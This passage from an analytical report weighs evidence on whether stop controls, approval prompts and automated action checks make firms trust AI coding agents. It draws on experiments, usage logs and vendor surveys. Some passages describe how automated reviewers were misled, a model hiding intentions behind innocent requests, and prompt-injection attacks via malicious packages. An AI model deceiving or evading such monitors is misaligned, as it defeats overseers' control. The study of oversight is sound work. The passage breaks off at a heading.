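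A stop control is less precise than an adjustment, though. A person who can only stop the machine can't repeatedly make good results slightly worse, but one mistaken stop may lose the entire job. Neither Dietvorst and colleagues nor the researchers who followed them gave participants a stop button, so their results apply to stop controls only by analogy.

### Students and an agent that sends email

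A forecasting model gives a person a number to use, whereas an agent may act before anyone reads its output. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) watched 20 computer science undergraduates use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and can execute commands, change files and send messages. All of them knew chatbots well, but none had used an agent of this kind.

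Each student worked through the same five tasks rather than choosing what to delegate. The tasks used invented documents and a test email account. The agent had to find a tuition deadline in a folder of documents, draft and send an email to a professor, compare three internship offers, plan two days of work, and check which version of an assignment was ready to submit. After each task, the students rated the agent on five-point scales.

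| Task | Success | Trust | Wish that the agent would ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Draft and send an email | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check a submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students remarked that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 said they had wanted a preview. One admitted having told the agent to send it, but still thought it should have waited for a person to review the text. Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for regret that the agent acted without authorisation, even though it did the job competently. A milder case came up in the scheduling task, where eight students were surprised that the agent had written a file to their folder.

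The researchers expected the assignment check to have the highest stakes, but it produced almost no demand for approval. They think students wanted approval more for the email because it goes to someone else and can't be recalled, whereas a student can look at the recommended file before submitting it. That is plausible, but the researchers acknowledge that the tasks differed in several other ways. The students also thought the agent did worst on the email, so some of their distrust may have been about the writing.

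With only 20 participants from a single department, the exact averages don't mean much, but the pattern is still informative. The students were fairly content to let the agent work without asking on four of the five tasks, but nearly all wanted it to stop and ask on the other. An agent that never sought approval irritated them, and one that sought it for everything would have done so too.

None of this is evidence about a stop key, which would have been useless once the email had been sent. A stop key helps with damage that builds up over minutes or hours, such as an agent corrupting a customer table row by row. Harm from a single irreversible step has to be prevented beforehand, by an approval prompt, a pause the agent initiates or a limit on its permissions.

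At the end of the session, 15 of the 20 participants asked for better previews and 13 for stronger confirmation prompts, though they might not read them. Pochampally and colleagues cite an experiment by He and colleagues on agents that act as daily assistants, in which users easily misplaced their trust when a plan looked plausible but contained subtle errors.

### One dangerous command among the prompts

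Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, now runs in auto mode by default. This mode approves actions automatically, but a separate program blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company compared this program with human reviewers while preparing the change, and measured how often people refuse a dangerous action when an approval prompt shows it to them.

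A research firm working for Anthropic recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what it described as a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the firm recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved.

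Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused the command. The automated check blocked 937 (89 per cent) of the same commands. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and let through 6 that testers refused.

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

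If a customer had used both, with either able to stop the command, they would have caught 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6 per cent. The human reviewer adds about half a percentage point. One might have hoped that people would be good at spotting exactly the commands that a program misses, but the testers refused only 6 of those 116, or about 5 per cent, against 15 per cent of the commands that the program blocked. (Six is a small number, so the 5 per cent is rough.)

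Testers were also less likely to refuse a dangerous command that came later in a session. They refused about 17 per cent of those that came early and about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The automated check did equally well throughout. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline compares different people and doesn't track anyone's attention over time. If careless testers clicked through more prompts before the dangerous one appeared, their carelessness would explain part of the decline, rather than fatigue.

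Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, since about five in six testers approved the command even early in a session. If a developer cut the number of prompts by nine tenths, its users might go back to catching about 17 per cent of bad commands. That is still well below the 45 per cent or so of failures that the retailer's engineer had to catch before the overnight job was worth giving to the agent.

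The sample is large enough that chance would shift the 13.6 per cent by only a couple of points either way. The test conditions are a bigger reason to doubt the figure. No tester's own code was at risk, and people may read more carefully when a mistake would wipe out a week of their own work. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which probably made them more careful than someone working alone. In Anthropic's usage records, people approve nearly every prompt, which suggests that real users aren't much more suspicious, though most of the actions they approve are presumably harmless.

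Anthropic also sells the product, paid for the study and published the results to justify a change it was making. That isn't a reason to dismiss the results, but the report doesn't include the rate at which the testers or the check refused *safe* commands in the experiment. A program that blocked everything would score 100 per cent on this test but would be useless. Anthropic presumably wouldn't make such a program its default, but without the rate of false alarms a buyer can't work out how much work would be lost to achieve the 89 per cent.

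The programmer Simon Willison, in a 2026 post on *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts the main conclusion. He thinks that asking people to click "OK" every few steps clearly won't produce safe behaviour, though he points out that the check would still have missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands. He is more cautious about a wider claim in Anthropic's announcement about prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or a file. A testing company that Anthropic commissioned made 720 such attacks on Anthropic's recent models in auto mode, and none succeeded. Willison wants more independent confirmation of that result. He doesn't see how any version of the check could protect against, for example, a malicious software package whose instructions tell the agent to download a second package before running the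 tests. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

This evidence concerns approval prompts and automated blocking, so it doesn't directly measure how well people use a stop control. They could do better or worse with one. The prompt showed testers the dangerous command, whereas the retailer's engineer has to notice the problem herself, and at 3 a.m. she could easily do worse than 13.6 per cent. But she can respond to a command's effects, for example when an alarm reports that the number of customer records has suddenly halved, instead of having to judge the command by its text before it runs. She also hasn't spent the evening dismissing fifty harmless approval prompts.

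An automated check could also notice problems for her. Anthropic's design has a version of this. After the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions. Human reviewers did worse than the automated check in the experiment, but a person who gets a prompt because something has just gone wrong may well read it more carefully than one who gets prompts all day. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, which would include the retailer's database. Judging by Anthropic's own test, such a review is worth having only if it is very different from clicking through prompts.

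Commercially, the test mostly weakens one argument for frequent prompts. A customer who replaces them with an automated check may lose very little protection and gain an agent that works without interruption. That would help a developer sell an agent that seldom pauses. The test does not show whether the same customer would pay for a better stop key.

### From laboratory choices to purchases

In these experiments, the researchers assigned the amount of control at random and kept the machine the same, so when more people chose the adjustable model, the option to adjust it must have been the reason. By contrast, a firm that gives wide permissions to a stoppable agent may do so because it likes the brand. The researchers also observed actual choices, with some money at stake. The experiments therefore show that control *can* cause people to use a machine they would otherwise refuse, and that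 the effect is large enough to matter to developers.

These experiments provide much less evidence about revenue, because nobody had to accept a slower model, a higher price or a lower completion rate to get control, as a positive alignment tax would require. The closest thing to a price is the money people lost by refusing the model. In the second round of the third experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who relied on their own forecasts missed by 24.5 percentiles on average, and those who used the model's missed by 18.2. Under the payment rule, that gap was worth roughly 10 cents of a possible 50. But the people who relied on their own forecasts didn't knowingly pay 10 cents for control, since many of them probably thought they would beat the model.

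The experiments also offered people only one machine, and the usual alternative was to do the task themselves, whereas a firm buying an agent can choose from several. Letting people adjust the machine's output by 2 percentiles worked about as well as letting them adjust it by 10, which supports the earlier objection that no seller can charge more for a stop control when every rival offers one that seems to work. If so, control would increase the use of agents in general but do little to reward the developer of the most reliably stoppable one.

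An experiment could come closer to a real purchase by making participants pay for control. They could choose between an agent with an ordinary stop key and one with a more reliable key but a lower bonus rate. The experimenter could then measure how much of the bonus they give up for the more reliable key, and whether they assign riskier tasks to that agent. Some stop orders would have to fail, so that participants had a reason to care about the difference. Even this would measure only what individuals do with small sums over an hour or so. In a firm, the engineer who would press the key is often not the person who signs the contract, and someone else may be responsible for the loss.

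## What usage records of deployed agents show

Companies that sell coding agents can observe how people use them for months, rather than the hour an experimenter gets. Their logs record which permissions people grant, how long the agent works before it stops, and who stopped it. The users are also doing their own work, so a bad command can harm them. But no company gives some customers an agent they can stop and others one they can't, so the logs are much better evidence of how people supervise agents than of why they trust them.

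The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers late 2025 and the first weeks of 2026. It draws on Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow a whole session, and on the public API, which other firms use to build their own agents on Claude. In the API traffic, Anthropic can see only separate tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command or sending an email, and it sampled nearly a million of them. The researchers couldn't read the conversations for privacy reasons, so Claude classified them, and the figures on people's reasons for acting therefore depend on a model's judgement.

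### Fewer prompts, more interruptions

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Claude Code at the time asked for approval by default before every file write and shell command. Users could turn the prompts off, and did so more often as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 per cent.

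Experienced users also interrupted more. People with about 10 sessions behind them interrupted Claude in 5 per cent of turns, and experienced users in about 9 per cent. (A turn runs from the moment Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.)

Anthropic thinks the two figures reflect a change in how people supervise, though they seem to contradict each other if both are treated as measures of trust. Someone who approves each action can refuse a bad command at the prompt, so she seldom has to halt Claude mid-task. Once she has turned the prompts off, she has to interrupt Claude instead. On this account, the stop control replaces the prompts, which fits the case for stoppability.

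The change of setting probably explains only part of the rise in interruptions, though. If each setting had a fixed interruption rate and all sessions had equally many turns, people would have to interrupt 21 per cent of turns under auto-approve and only 1 per cent under approval prompts for interruptions to rise from 5 to 9 per cent while auto-approve rose from 20 to 40 per cent. A gap that wide seems unlikely. Longer turns also give people more opportunity to interrupt. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, or be better at judging when to step in.

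Most of the common reasons for interrupting Claude are to steer it or save time. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32 per cent of users interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, and 17 per cent did so because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. Others already had the help they needed, wanted to take the next step themselves, or had changed their minds about the task. Anthropic doesn't list preventing damage among the common reasons, though some of the corrections presumably did prevent damage.

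So a stop control has an everyday use even when nothing dangerous is happening, because a user can press Escape when an agent has misread her request instead of waiting while it does ten minutes of work in the wrong direction. The theory described earlier included only the failures a control cuts short, so it leaves out part of this commercial benefit. But an ordinary key that halts an ordinary process is enough to provide the benefit, and the user doesn't need an agent that would still halt if it had a strong reason not to.

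### When the agent stops itself

Claude also paused to ask questions more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but concedes that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or ask at the wrong moments.

Claude was seeking approval before an action in only 11 per cent of these pauses, which bears on the complaint that customers dislike agents that keep asking. In 35 per cent it was offering the user a choice between approaches, in 21 per cent gathering diagnostic information or test results, in 13 per cent clarifying a vague request, and in 12 per cent asking for a password or other access it lacked.

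A model less inclined to ask questions could skip some of these, but it would still need passwords. If the retailer's agent stops at 2 a.m. because it has no login, the remedy is to prepare the job better. The low share of requests for approval also offers some reassurance to developers who fear that training an agent to accept stop orders will make it constantly ask for permission. That reassurance is limited because Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to ask clarifying questions and published no comparison with a model that lacked this training.

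### How long and how risky the work is

The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. At the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, the length rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat as the user base doubled and people came back from their holidays, perhaps to more tightly defined work. The rise was smooth, even when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic infers that better models weren't the only cause, and that heavy users were coming to trust the tool and giving it more ambitious tasks.

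Anthropic's own staff needed to step in less. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The simplest explanation is that the agent got better, which is what people who think customers just want the job done would expect. (Interventions per session can fall while interruptions per turn rise with experience, because the two figures use different units and come from different people.)

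Anthropic concludes that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours. If something other than competence limits autonomy, a better stop control might ease that limit. But Anthropic admits that METR's figure isn't directly comparable with its own, because METR's refers to how long a person would need, and an agent may finish five hours of human work in forty minutes.

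The short median turn also limits what one can conclude from the interruption rate. A user whose agent works for 45 seconds at a time is probably still at her desk. Anthropic doesn't break interruptions down by length of turn, so the retailer can't use the 9 per cent figure to estimate how likely its engineer is to notice a failure at 3 a.m. The figure also counts interruptions as a share of all turns, most of which contain nothing harmful, so it doesn't measure what share of harmful actions users catch.

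Anthropic had Claude score the tool calls in the API records from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, then averaged the scores within groups of similar actions. Sending meeting reminders scored 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while deploying fixes to live web applications scored 4.8 for autonomy and 3.6 for risk. Few groups scored high on both, and many of the high-risk groups looked like security tests. Only 0.8 per cent of actions appeared to be irreversible. Some form of human involvement appeared in 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits because Claude sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

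In the earlier calculation, a stop control was worth most on jobs where a runaway failure would be expensive, and such jobs are still scarce in these records. Customers may be holding them back until they can control agents better, but they may just as well doubt that agents are competent enough, or not have tried yet. The logs contain only the work that customers gave to agents, so they can't be used to determine why people still do the rest.

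### An independent check

A company that sells an agent has an interest in finding that its customers supervise it sensibly. In the Stanford project *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had installed a tool that logs their work with coding agents. The sessions cover eight widely used agents, including Codex, Cursor and GitHub's Copilot, but about 69 per cent come from Claude Code. The researchers used only the Claude Code sessions for their comparison with Anthropic's study.

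| Claude Code | Anthropic, late 2025 to early 2026 | Baumann and colleagues, January to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median turn | About 45 seconds | About 20 seconds |
| 99.9th-percentile turn | Over 45 minutes at its peak | 55 minutes |
| Turns the user interrupts | 5% (new users) to 9% (experienced) | About 4.5% |
| Turns in which the agent asks | More than users interrupt | About 3% |

The interruption rates are similar, which is some reason to trust both. But the samples differ on how often the agent asked questions. In the Stanford data, users stopped the agent more often than it stopped to ask. Baumann and colleagues call the gap surprising. Their example of an agent's question uses a special tool that presents the user with options. If they counted only uses of that tool, they would have missed questions that Claude typed as ordinary text. It's also possible that open-source developers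 give clearer instructions.

Between February and the late summer of 2026, the share of sampled sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99 per cent of the committed code rose from under 20 per cent to over 50 per cent. The rate of interruption stayed roughly flat, though one would expect it to fall if people stopped supervising as they handed over more work. However, the group of developers in the sample changed a lot over those months, so this isn't a record of the same people delegating more.

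Interrupting is a fairly small part of how these developers keep control. They pushed back after the agent had finished on about 46 per cent of prompts, by correcting it, rejecting what it had done or reporting that it didn't work. That makes pushback about ten times as common as interruption. The 46 per cent figure is rough, because a small language model sorted the replies and agreed with human labels in only 79 of 100 test cases. Developers can wait for the agent to finish because uncommitted code is easy to throw away. This supports the earlier suspicion that good backups may matter more to a firm than a quick halt.

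Neither method catches everything. Baumann and colleagues ran a security scanner on committed code and found 0.47 new warnings per 1,000 lines where the agent had written almost all of it, compared with 0.12 where people had written it all. A warning isn't proof of a security hole. But developers had already done whatever checking they did before committing this code, and a stop key doesn't help with flaws they never notice.

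The sample consists of early adopters working in public, and about 16 per cent of the sessions come from the logging company's own repository. It excludes sessions that developers abandoned without committing anything, so the most frustrating failures are probably missing.

### Approval fatigue and the new default

In August 2026, Anthropic replaced approval prompts with its automated check as the default in Claude Code. The records it published to justify the change are the best evidence on how people respond to prompts in real work. Users approved 97 per cent of the prompts. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, quotes an earlier figure of 93 per cent.

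Most of the commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people have stopped reading them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that even OpenAI's automated reviewer for Codex approved 99.1 per cent of the actions it examined in a sample of the company's own traffic. Anthropic's experiment, in which most of the paid testers approved a dangerous command, is stronger evidence of inattention.

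Users behaved quite differently when Claude presented a plan for the whole task. They rejected 39 per cent of plans. Baumann and colleagues found a similar pattern in their own data: the step at which Claude finishes planning and is about to start work makes up 0.1 per cent of tool calls, but it was the last thing the agent did in 14.7 per cent of interrupted turns. (Some of these may be plan rejections that the software logs as interruptions.)

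Part of the difference must be that plans are wrong more often than commands. But developers also see plans less often, can judge them against what they want without having to parse a shell command, and lose no work by rejecting them. This suggests that people will exercise control when the decision is rare, easy to understand and worth making. Spending half an hour on the agent's plan at 6 p.m. would probably protect the retailer better than answering fifty prompts during the night.

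Many users were already avoiding permission prompts. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow practically any command. Sixty-two per cent of all users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed.

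That is strong evidence that people will give up protection to avoid permission prompts, but weaker evidence that they don't care about control, since the stop key still works in bypass mode. Mint's *Anthropic turns Claude Code's auto mode on by default* reports that Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code at Anthropic, wrote that he and his team use auto mode exclusively and that he "couldn't imagine going back to permission prompts!" He didn't propose giving up the stop key, but presumably nobody asked him about it.

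The new default applied from 14 August to individual subscribers and the Team plan for businesses. Auto mode remained opt-in for Claude Enterprise, the API and the cloud platforms that resell Claude, to give administrators time to review it. Anthropic planned to make it the default there within about a month. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week for individuals and Team customers. It said Enterprise administrators would get an email before the change reached their organisations.

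The slower schedule for enterprises, which can also turn auto mode off entirely, fits the idea that large customers want a say in how much an agent may do. This is weak evidence, because software companies often give large customers notice of any kind of change. But it suggests that the developer tired of clicking and the administrator responsible for the firm's systems may want different things.

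The automated check uses some extra computing for every action, which is a small alignment tax. Users paid for it until August, when Anthropic stopped charging subscribers on the individual and Team plans for it and said it intended to do the same for its other customers. A company would have little reason to give a safety feature away if customers were eager to pay more for a safer agent. But Anthropic may expect to earn the money back through heavier use, in which case the feature would still pay for itself.

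### Output and harm under the automated check

Anthropic reports that users of auto mode on its Team and Enterprise plans produced about 25 per cent more pull requests (proposed code changes) than others. *Running auto mode in production*, Anthropic's collection of customer stories, says that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions in auto mode as under the old default (Vorwerck, 2026). Vorwerck appears to count an approval prompt as an interruption, so much of that gain comes directly from removing the prompts.

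Developers chose whether to turn on auto mode, and those who did may already have been more productive or enthusiastic. Vaughan (2026), a writer on Codex, cites an internal Microsoft study in which staff who adopted Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot command-line agent merged about 24 per cent more pull requests than those who adopted neither. That gap is almost the same size as the one in Anthropic's study, even though Microsoft compared using an agent with not using one and Anthropic compared two ways of supervising an agent. The similarity may be a coincidence, but it would also occur if much of each gap came from differences between early adopters and other developers. A count of pull requests also doesn't measure the quality of the changes.

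From May to June 2026, Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. In 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions, the agent did something without being explicitly asked that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4 per cent of sessions under the automated check. The gap held at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

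These are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how often it flags each kind. Suppose there are 10,000 manual sessions and 10,000 automated ones, and the safety systems flag 100 of the manual ones and 300 of the automated ones. Then about 6 manual sessions and 7 automated ones contain serious unrequested harm, so the automated check does slightly worse. It does worse whenever automated sessions are more than about 2.6 times as likely to get flagged as manual ones. That might happen if they run longer and so contain more that looks suspicious, though they could also get flagged less. The users also differ, and their tasks may too. The result is still useful because it agrees with the experiment with paid testers, but it would be weak evidence alone.

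Vorwerck's customers are success stories that the seller picked, and they are useful mainly for showing what work the engineers don't hand over to agents. Kai Zhou of Nuro, which develops driverless vehicles, started an agent at 10 p.m. It worked until 5 a.m. and left three pull requests for him. The run was about as long as the retailer's overnight job and far less risky. The agent had a measurable target to improve, it produced proposals for people to review, and Nuro's engineers block the most dangerous commands in their settings. Zhou was presumably asleep for much of the night, so a stop key would have been of little use to him.

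People relax about work they can inspect or reverse, but still want to approve actions they can't take back. When Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, Zhou goes back to checking each review before it goes out. An engineer at the health-technology company Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Chad Kunsman, who works at the payroll and software company Gusto, verifies every tool call by hand when the agent touches production systems. Similarly, the students were happy to let an agent read their files but wanted it to ask before emailing a professor.

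Nuro is also a small example of a safety feature widening deployment. Its engineers hated the permission prompts, but the company considered skipping the checks too dangerous to allow, for security and legal reasons. Zhou had begun to build his own automated check before Anthropic released one. An automated check made longer unattended work acceptable to a company that would otherwise have refused it. This is roughly how a negative alignment tax should work, except that the safeguard was not the ability to halt the agent, which every version already had.

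### OpenAI and Cursor

OpenAI's records for Codex look much like Anthropic's. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer where it can edit certain files and run commands but has no internet access. It needs approval to do anything outside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues describe users who got tired of approving requests and switched to full access, or who wrote rules permitting every command that begins with "python". One person had set Codex to always allow a command that launches a second copy of Codex with no restrictions.

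OpenAI illustrates its internal use of the automated reviewer with a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions. Codex took 9,280 of them within the sandbox. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have stopped the work until a person answered. The reviewer approved 713 and refused 7. After 4 of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other 3 it stopped and asked the user. A user would therefore face 3 stops instead of 720, in line with the roughly 200-fold reduction that OpenAI reports overall.

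By April 2026, this mode accounted for most of the text that Codex's desktop app processed within OpenAI. Trębacz and colleagues write that the mode was cautious enough for the company's security teams and unobtrusive enough for its researchers. This is another case of an organisation giving an agent more freedom because of a safeguard, although OpenAI's staff were using their employer's own product.

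They also report that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands it should have refused, and that a model hiding its intentions could write an innocent-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer doesn't check. The reviewer is therefore no substitute for an agent that doesn't resist control, and none of these companies' usage figures measure whether an agent resists control.

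Cursor, which sells a code editor with built-in agents, reports that agents in its sandbox stop 40 per cent less often than agents outside it. It too has noticed that users stop reading approval requests carefully as the requests pile up, especially when running several agents. When a user complained in the Cursor forum thread *Deep dive on sandbox* that the sandbox was impractical, the company pointed him to a new automatic review mode that should drastically reduce permission requests.

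Three competing companies have spent money on making their agents stop less often for approval. They evidently believe that customers want agents that seldom pause, and they have far better data on their customers than outsiders do. All three also added some protection in place of the prompts they removed, although only removing the prompts would have been cheaper. They may have done this because customers demand it, or because they fear the publicity after an accident.

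### Every agent in the records has a stop control

These records fit the claim that people trust agents they can stop, but they don't show that the ability to stop an agent causes that trust. Users drop the approval prompts, keep the stop key and, in Anthropic's data, use it more. But users can halt Claude Code in every permission mode, and the stop key is the same in their first session as in their 750th, so it can't by itself explain why the use of auto-approve doubled. It might still be necessary for that increase. Testing this would require a comparison group of users whose agent couldn't be halted, or could be halted less reliably, and none of these studies has one.

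Several other things could explain the rise in autonomy. Users learn what the agent is good at and how to instruct it. The models improved during the study, so users often had a better agent in their later sessions. The agent also needed approval for every action by default, so new users who wanted to give it more freedom first had to find the setting to change that.

Self-selection could produce the same curve even if nobody changed. Take 1,000 new users, of whom 200 always use auto-approve and 800 never do. Suppose that 40 per cent of the first group reach 750 sessions, because they enjoy the tool, but only 15 per cent of the second group do. That leaves 80 people who always auto-approve and 120 who never do, so the share has risen from 20 to 40 per cent although nobody has come to trust the agent more. The users in Anthropic's data had all signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with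 750 sessions by the time it published the study in February had averaged about five a day, which is hardly typical. How much autonomy people grant also seems to depend partly on who they are, since Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) found in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that it varied more between developers than between kinds of work.

The companies could learn more from logs they already hold. They could follow individual users and check whether someone who successfully stops an agent gives it a longer task the next day. They could look for a software release with a slow or broken stop key and see whether its users went back to approving each action. A company adding a new way to stop an agent, such as a button on the user's phone, could offer it first to a random half of its customers and compare how much unattended work each half allows. The staggered change of default in August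 might show how removing prompts affects usage and renewals, but it can't show what a stop control is worth, because the stop control didn't change.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor publish figures on how rarely their agents pause, but in these accounts they don't report how often a stop order fails or how long an agent keeps working after one. Customers can use the figures to see which company has cut its prompts the most, but they have no comparable way to tell whose agent stops most reliably.

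## What firms and the public say in surveys

Unlike usage logs, surveys let researchers ask managers what work they keep from agents, why, and how quickly they could stop an agent that went wrong. They also cover many more kinds of firm than the coding records do. However, the managers are describing their own organisations, and most of the companies behind the surveys sell a solution to the problem their surveys report.

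### Who asked whom

*Stop scaling agentic AI on operating models built for control* (Daher, Fersht and Biswas, 2026) presents a survey by the analyst firm HFS Research in partnership with Infosys, which sells AI services to large companies. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) covers at length a survey that Cequence Security, which sells security software for agents, commissioned from the research firm EMA. Help Net Security covers a survey from the security company Illumio in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* and one from the consultancy Avanade in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*. Salt Security's *AI and API Security Trends 2026 (H2)* (2026), Harness' *The State of Agent DLC 2026* (2026) and Strike48's *Agentic Security Survey* (2026) all come from companies that sell tools for running or policing agents. The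 one survey of individuals comes from university researchers. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked American adults which tasks they would give an agent.

| Survey | Sponsor | Sample | Question, in substance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daher and colleagues | Infosys | 505 decision-makers at large firms | How widely does your most advanced agent operate? | 16% across the whole enterprise |
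| Daher and colleagues | Infosys | The same 505 | How comfortable are you with agents acting on sensitive data? | 12% comfortable, 53% only under clear rules |
| EMA, in SecureWorld | Cequence | 202 IT and security leaders | How fast could you contain an agent that exceeded its scope? | 32% within minutes, by automated means |
| Illumio, in Help Net Security | Illumio | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers | Does AI now take actions that needed human approval a year ago? | 70% yes |
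| Salt Security | Salt | Over 380 security and technology staff | Can you automatically stop an agent that behaves unexpectedly? | 17.5% yes |
| Harness | Harness | 700 technology staff at firms with agents | Could you disable or roll back an agent in under 15 minutes? | 76% believe so |
| Avanade, in Help Net Security | Avanade | 3,600 business decision-makers | Do AI initiatives need faster authorisation? | 87% yes, of whom 91% also want more effective control |
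| Strike48 | Strike48 | 100 heads of security | Are you ready to automate first-level security work fully? | 22% yes, though 84% think agents should do it |
| Wheeler and colleagues | None named | 289 US adults who had used AI | How much of this task would you want AI to do? | More for travel and communication, less for health |

A sponsor can influence a survey's results without falsifying anything, because it chooses the questions. Salt, which sells a product called Agentic Detection and Response, asked whether firms could stop a misbehaving agent automatically. Asking whether anyone could stop it by hand might have produced a much more reassuring figure.

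Some surveys also cover only firms that already use agents. Harness questioned only firms that had at least begun a live trial of them. According to a release on the news service AAP, all 804 respondents to an Economist Enterprise study supported by the data-security company Rubrik had agents running. Such surveys would miss any firms that refuse to use agents because they can't stop them reliably.

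### What firms keep back

In the HFS survey, 54 per cent of respondents said that their most advanced agent worked within one task or department, and 16 per cent said that it worked across the enterprise. Scope is a poor measure of deployment trust, although Daher and colleagues treat it as the clearest sign of how far a firm has got. An agent that books meeting rooms for every employee would count as enterprise-wide, while the retailer's overnight agent, which could wreck the whole order book, would count as handling a single task.

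Their question about sensitive data comes closer. The report's summary describes 12 per cent of firms as comfortable giving agents "broad" access, but those firms chose the answer that they trust agents to use sensitive data responsibly. Fifty-three per cent chose the next answer down, that agents get the data under clear rules for particular uses. A careful firm that thought highly of its agent could easily choose the second answer, since it would treat a good employee the same way. Only 8 per cent said that they actively restrict agents' access.

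Comfort with autonomous decisions varied widely around the 12 per cent average. HFS sorts firms into four stages of maturity, and 59 per cent of the most advanced were comfortable, compared with 2 per cent in the second stage and 7 per cent in the first. The advanced firms also have more monitoring and governance, but this is weak evidence that better control produces more trust. HFS lists comfort with autonomous decisions among the typical characteristics of the top stage, so the comparison is partly circular, and that group has only about 30 firms. Even a cleaner comparison wouldn't show whether those firms trusted their agents because they had built controls, or built controls because they had already decided to use agents heavily.

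HFS also asked executives what held them back from delegating more of their own work. Concern about privacy and behavioural tracking came first, at 47 per cent, followed by worry that errors could affect customers, performance or compliance, at 40 per cent. Another 28 per cent wanted to keep final control or oversight, and 26 per cent hadn't yet seen enough value. So control is a real reason for holding work back, but not the leading one. An executive who wants "final control" may also mean very different things by it. She may want a key that halts the agent, or to sign off each result, or simply to remain the person whom colleagues have to ask. (The option just above it, at 29 per cent, was that delegating would reduce her visibility or influence.)

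"Trust" is just as ambiguous. Fortune (2025) covered a Harvard Business Review survey in which 6 per cent of companies fully trusted agents with core processes, while 72 per cent of respondents thought the benefits of agents outweighed the risks. Both answers can be true, since many managers leave important work to colleagues they wouldn't claim to trust fully.

The EMA survey concerns projects that firms actually stopped, but it doesn't establish how many agent pilots fail. Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* reports that firms have paused indefinitely, discontinued or abandoned 31 per cent of agent pilots. According to TechInformed, however, EMA asked respondents what had happened to *most* of their pilots that did not reach production. Nineteen per cent answered that they had paused them indefinitely, and 12 per cent that they had discontinued or abandoned them. The 31 per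 cent is therefore a share of respondents, not of pilots, and would include a firm that put 38 of its 40 pilots into production and dropped the other two.

Infosecurity Magazine reports that security concerns were a major factor in 48.5 per cent of the stalls. This too may be a share of respondents, since 98 of the 202 respondents would also be 48.5 per cent. Either way, security was the leading reason, followed by gaps in managing identities and access at 22.3 per cent. This partly supports the view that developers lose business when customers can't control their agents. It is much weaker evidence for stop controls in particular, because "security" also covers stolen credentials, leaked data and outside attackers, and a stop key does little about most of those.

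Security worries don't often halt a whole programme either. In the same survey, 67.8 per cent of respondents said that a security or governance review had delayed or stopped a deployment, but just 2.5 per cent, or five people, had paused deployment over risk or governance. In another survey, for the access-management company Apono, 98 per cent of security professionals said such concerns had slowed deployments, added review steps or reduced the scope of projects, 24x7 reports. The 98 per cent would include a firm that added one extra review as well as a firm that cut its plans in half.

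### How quickly firms could stop an agent

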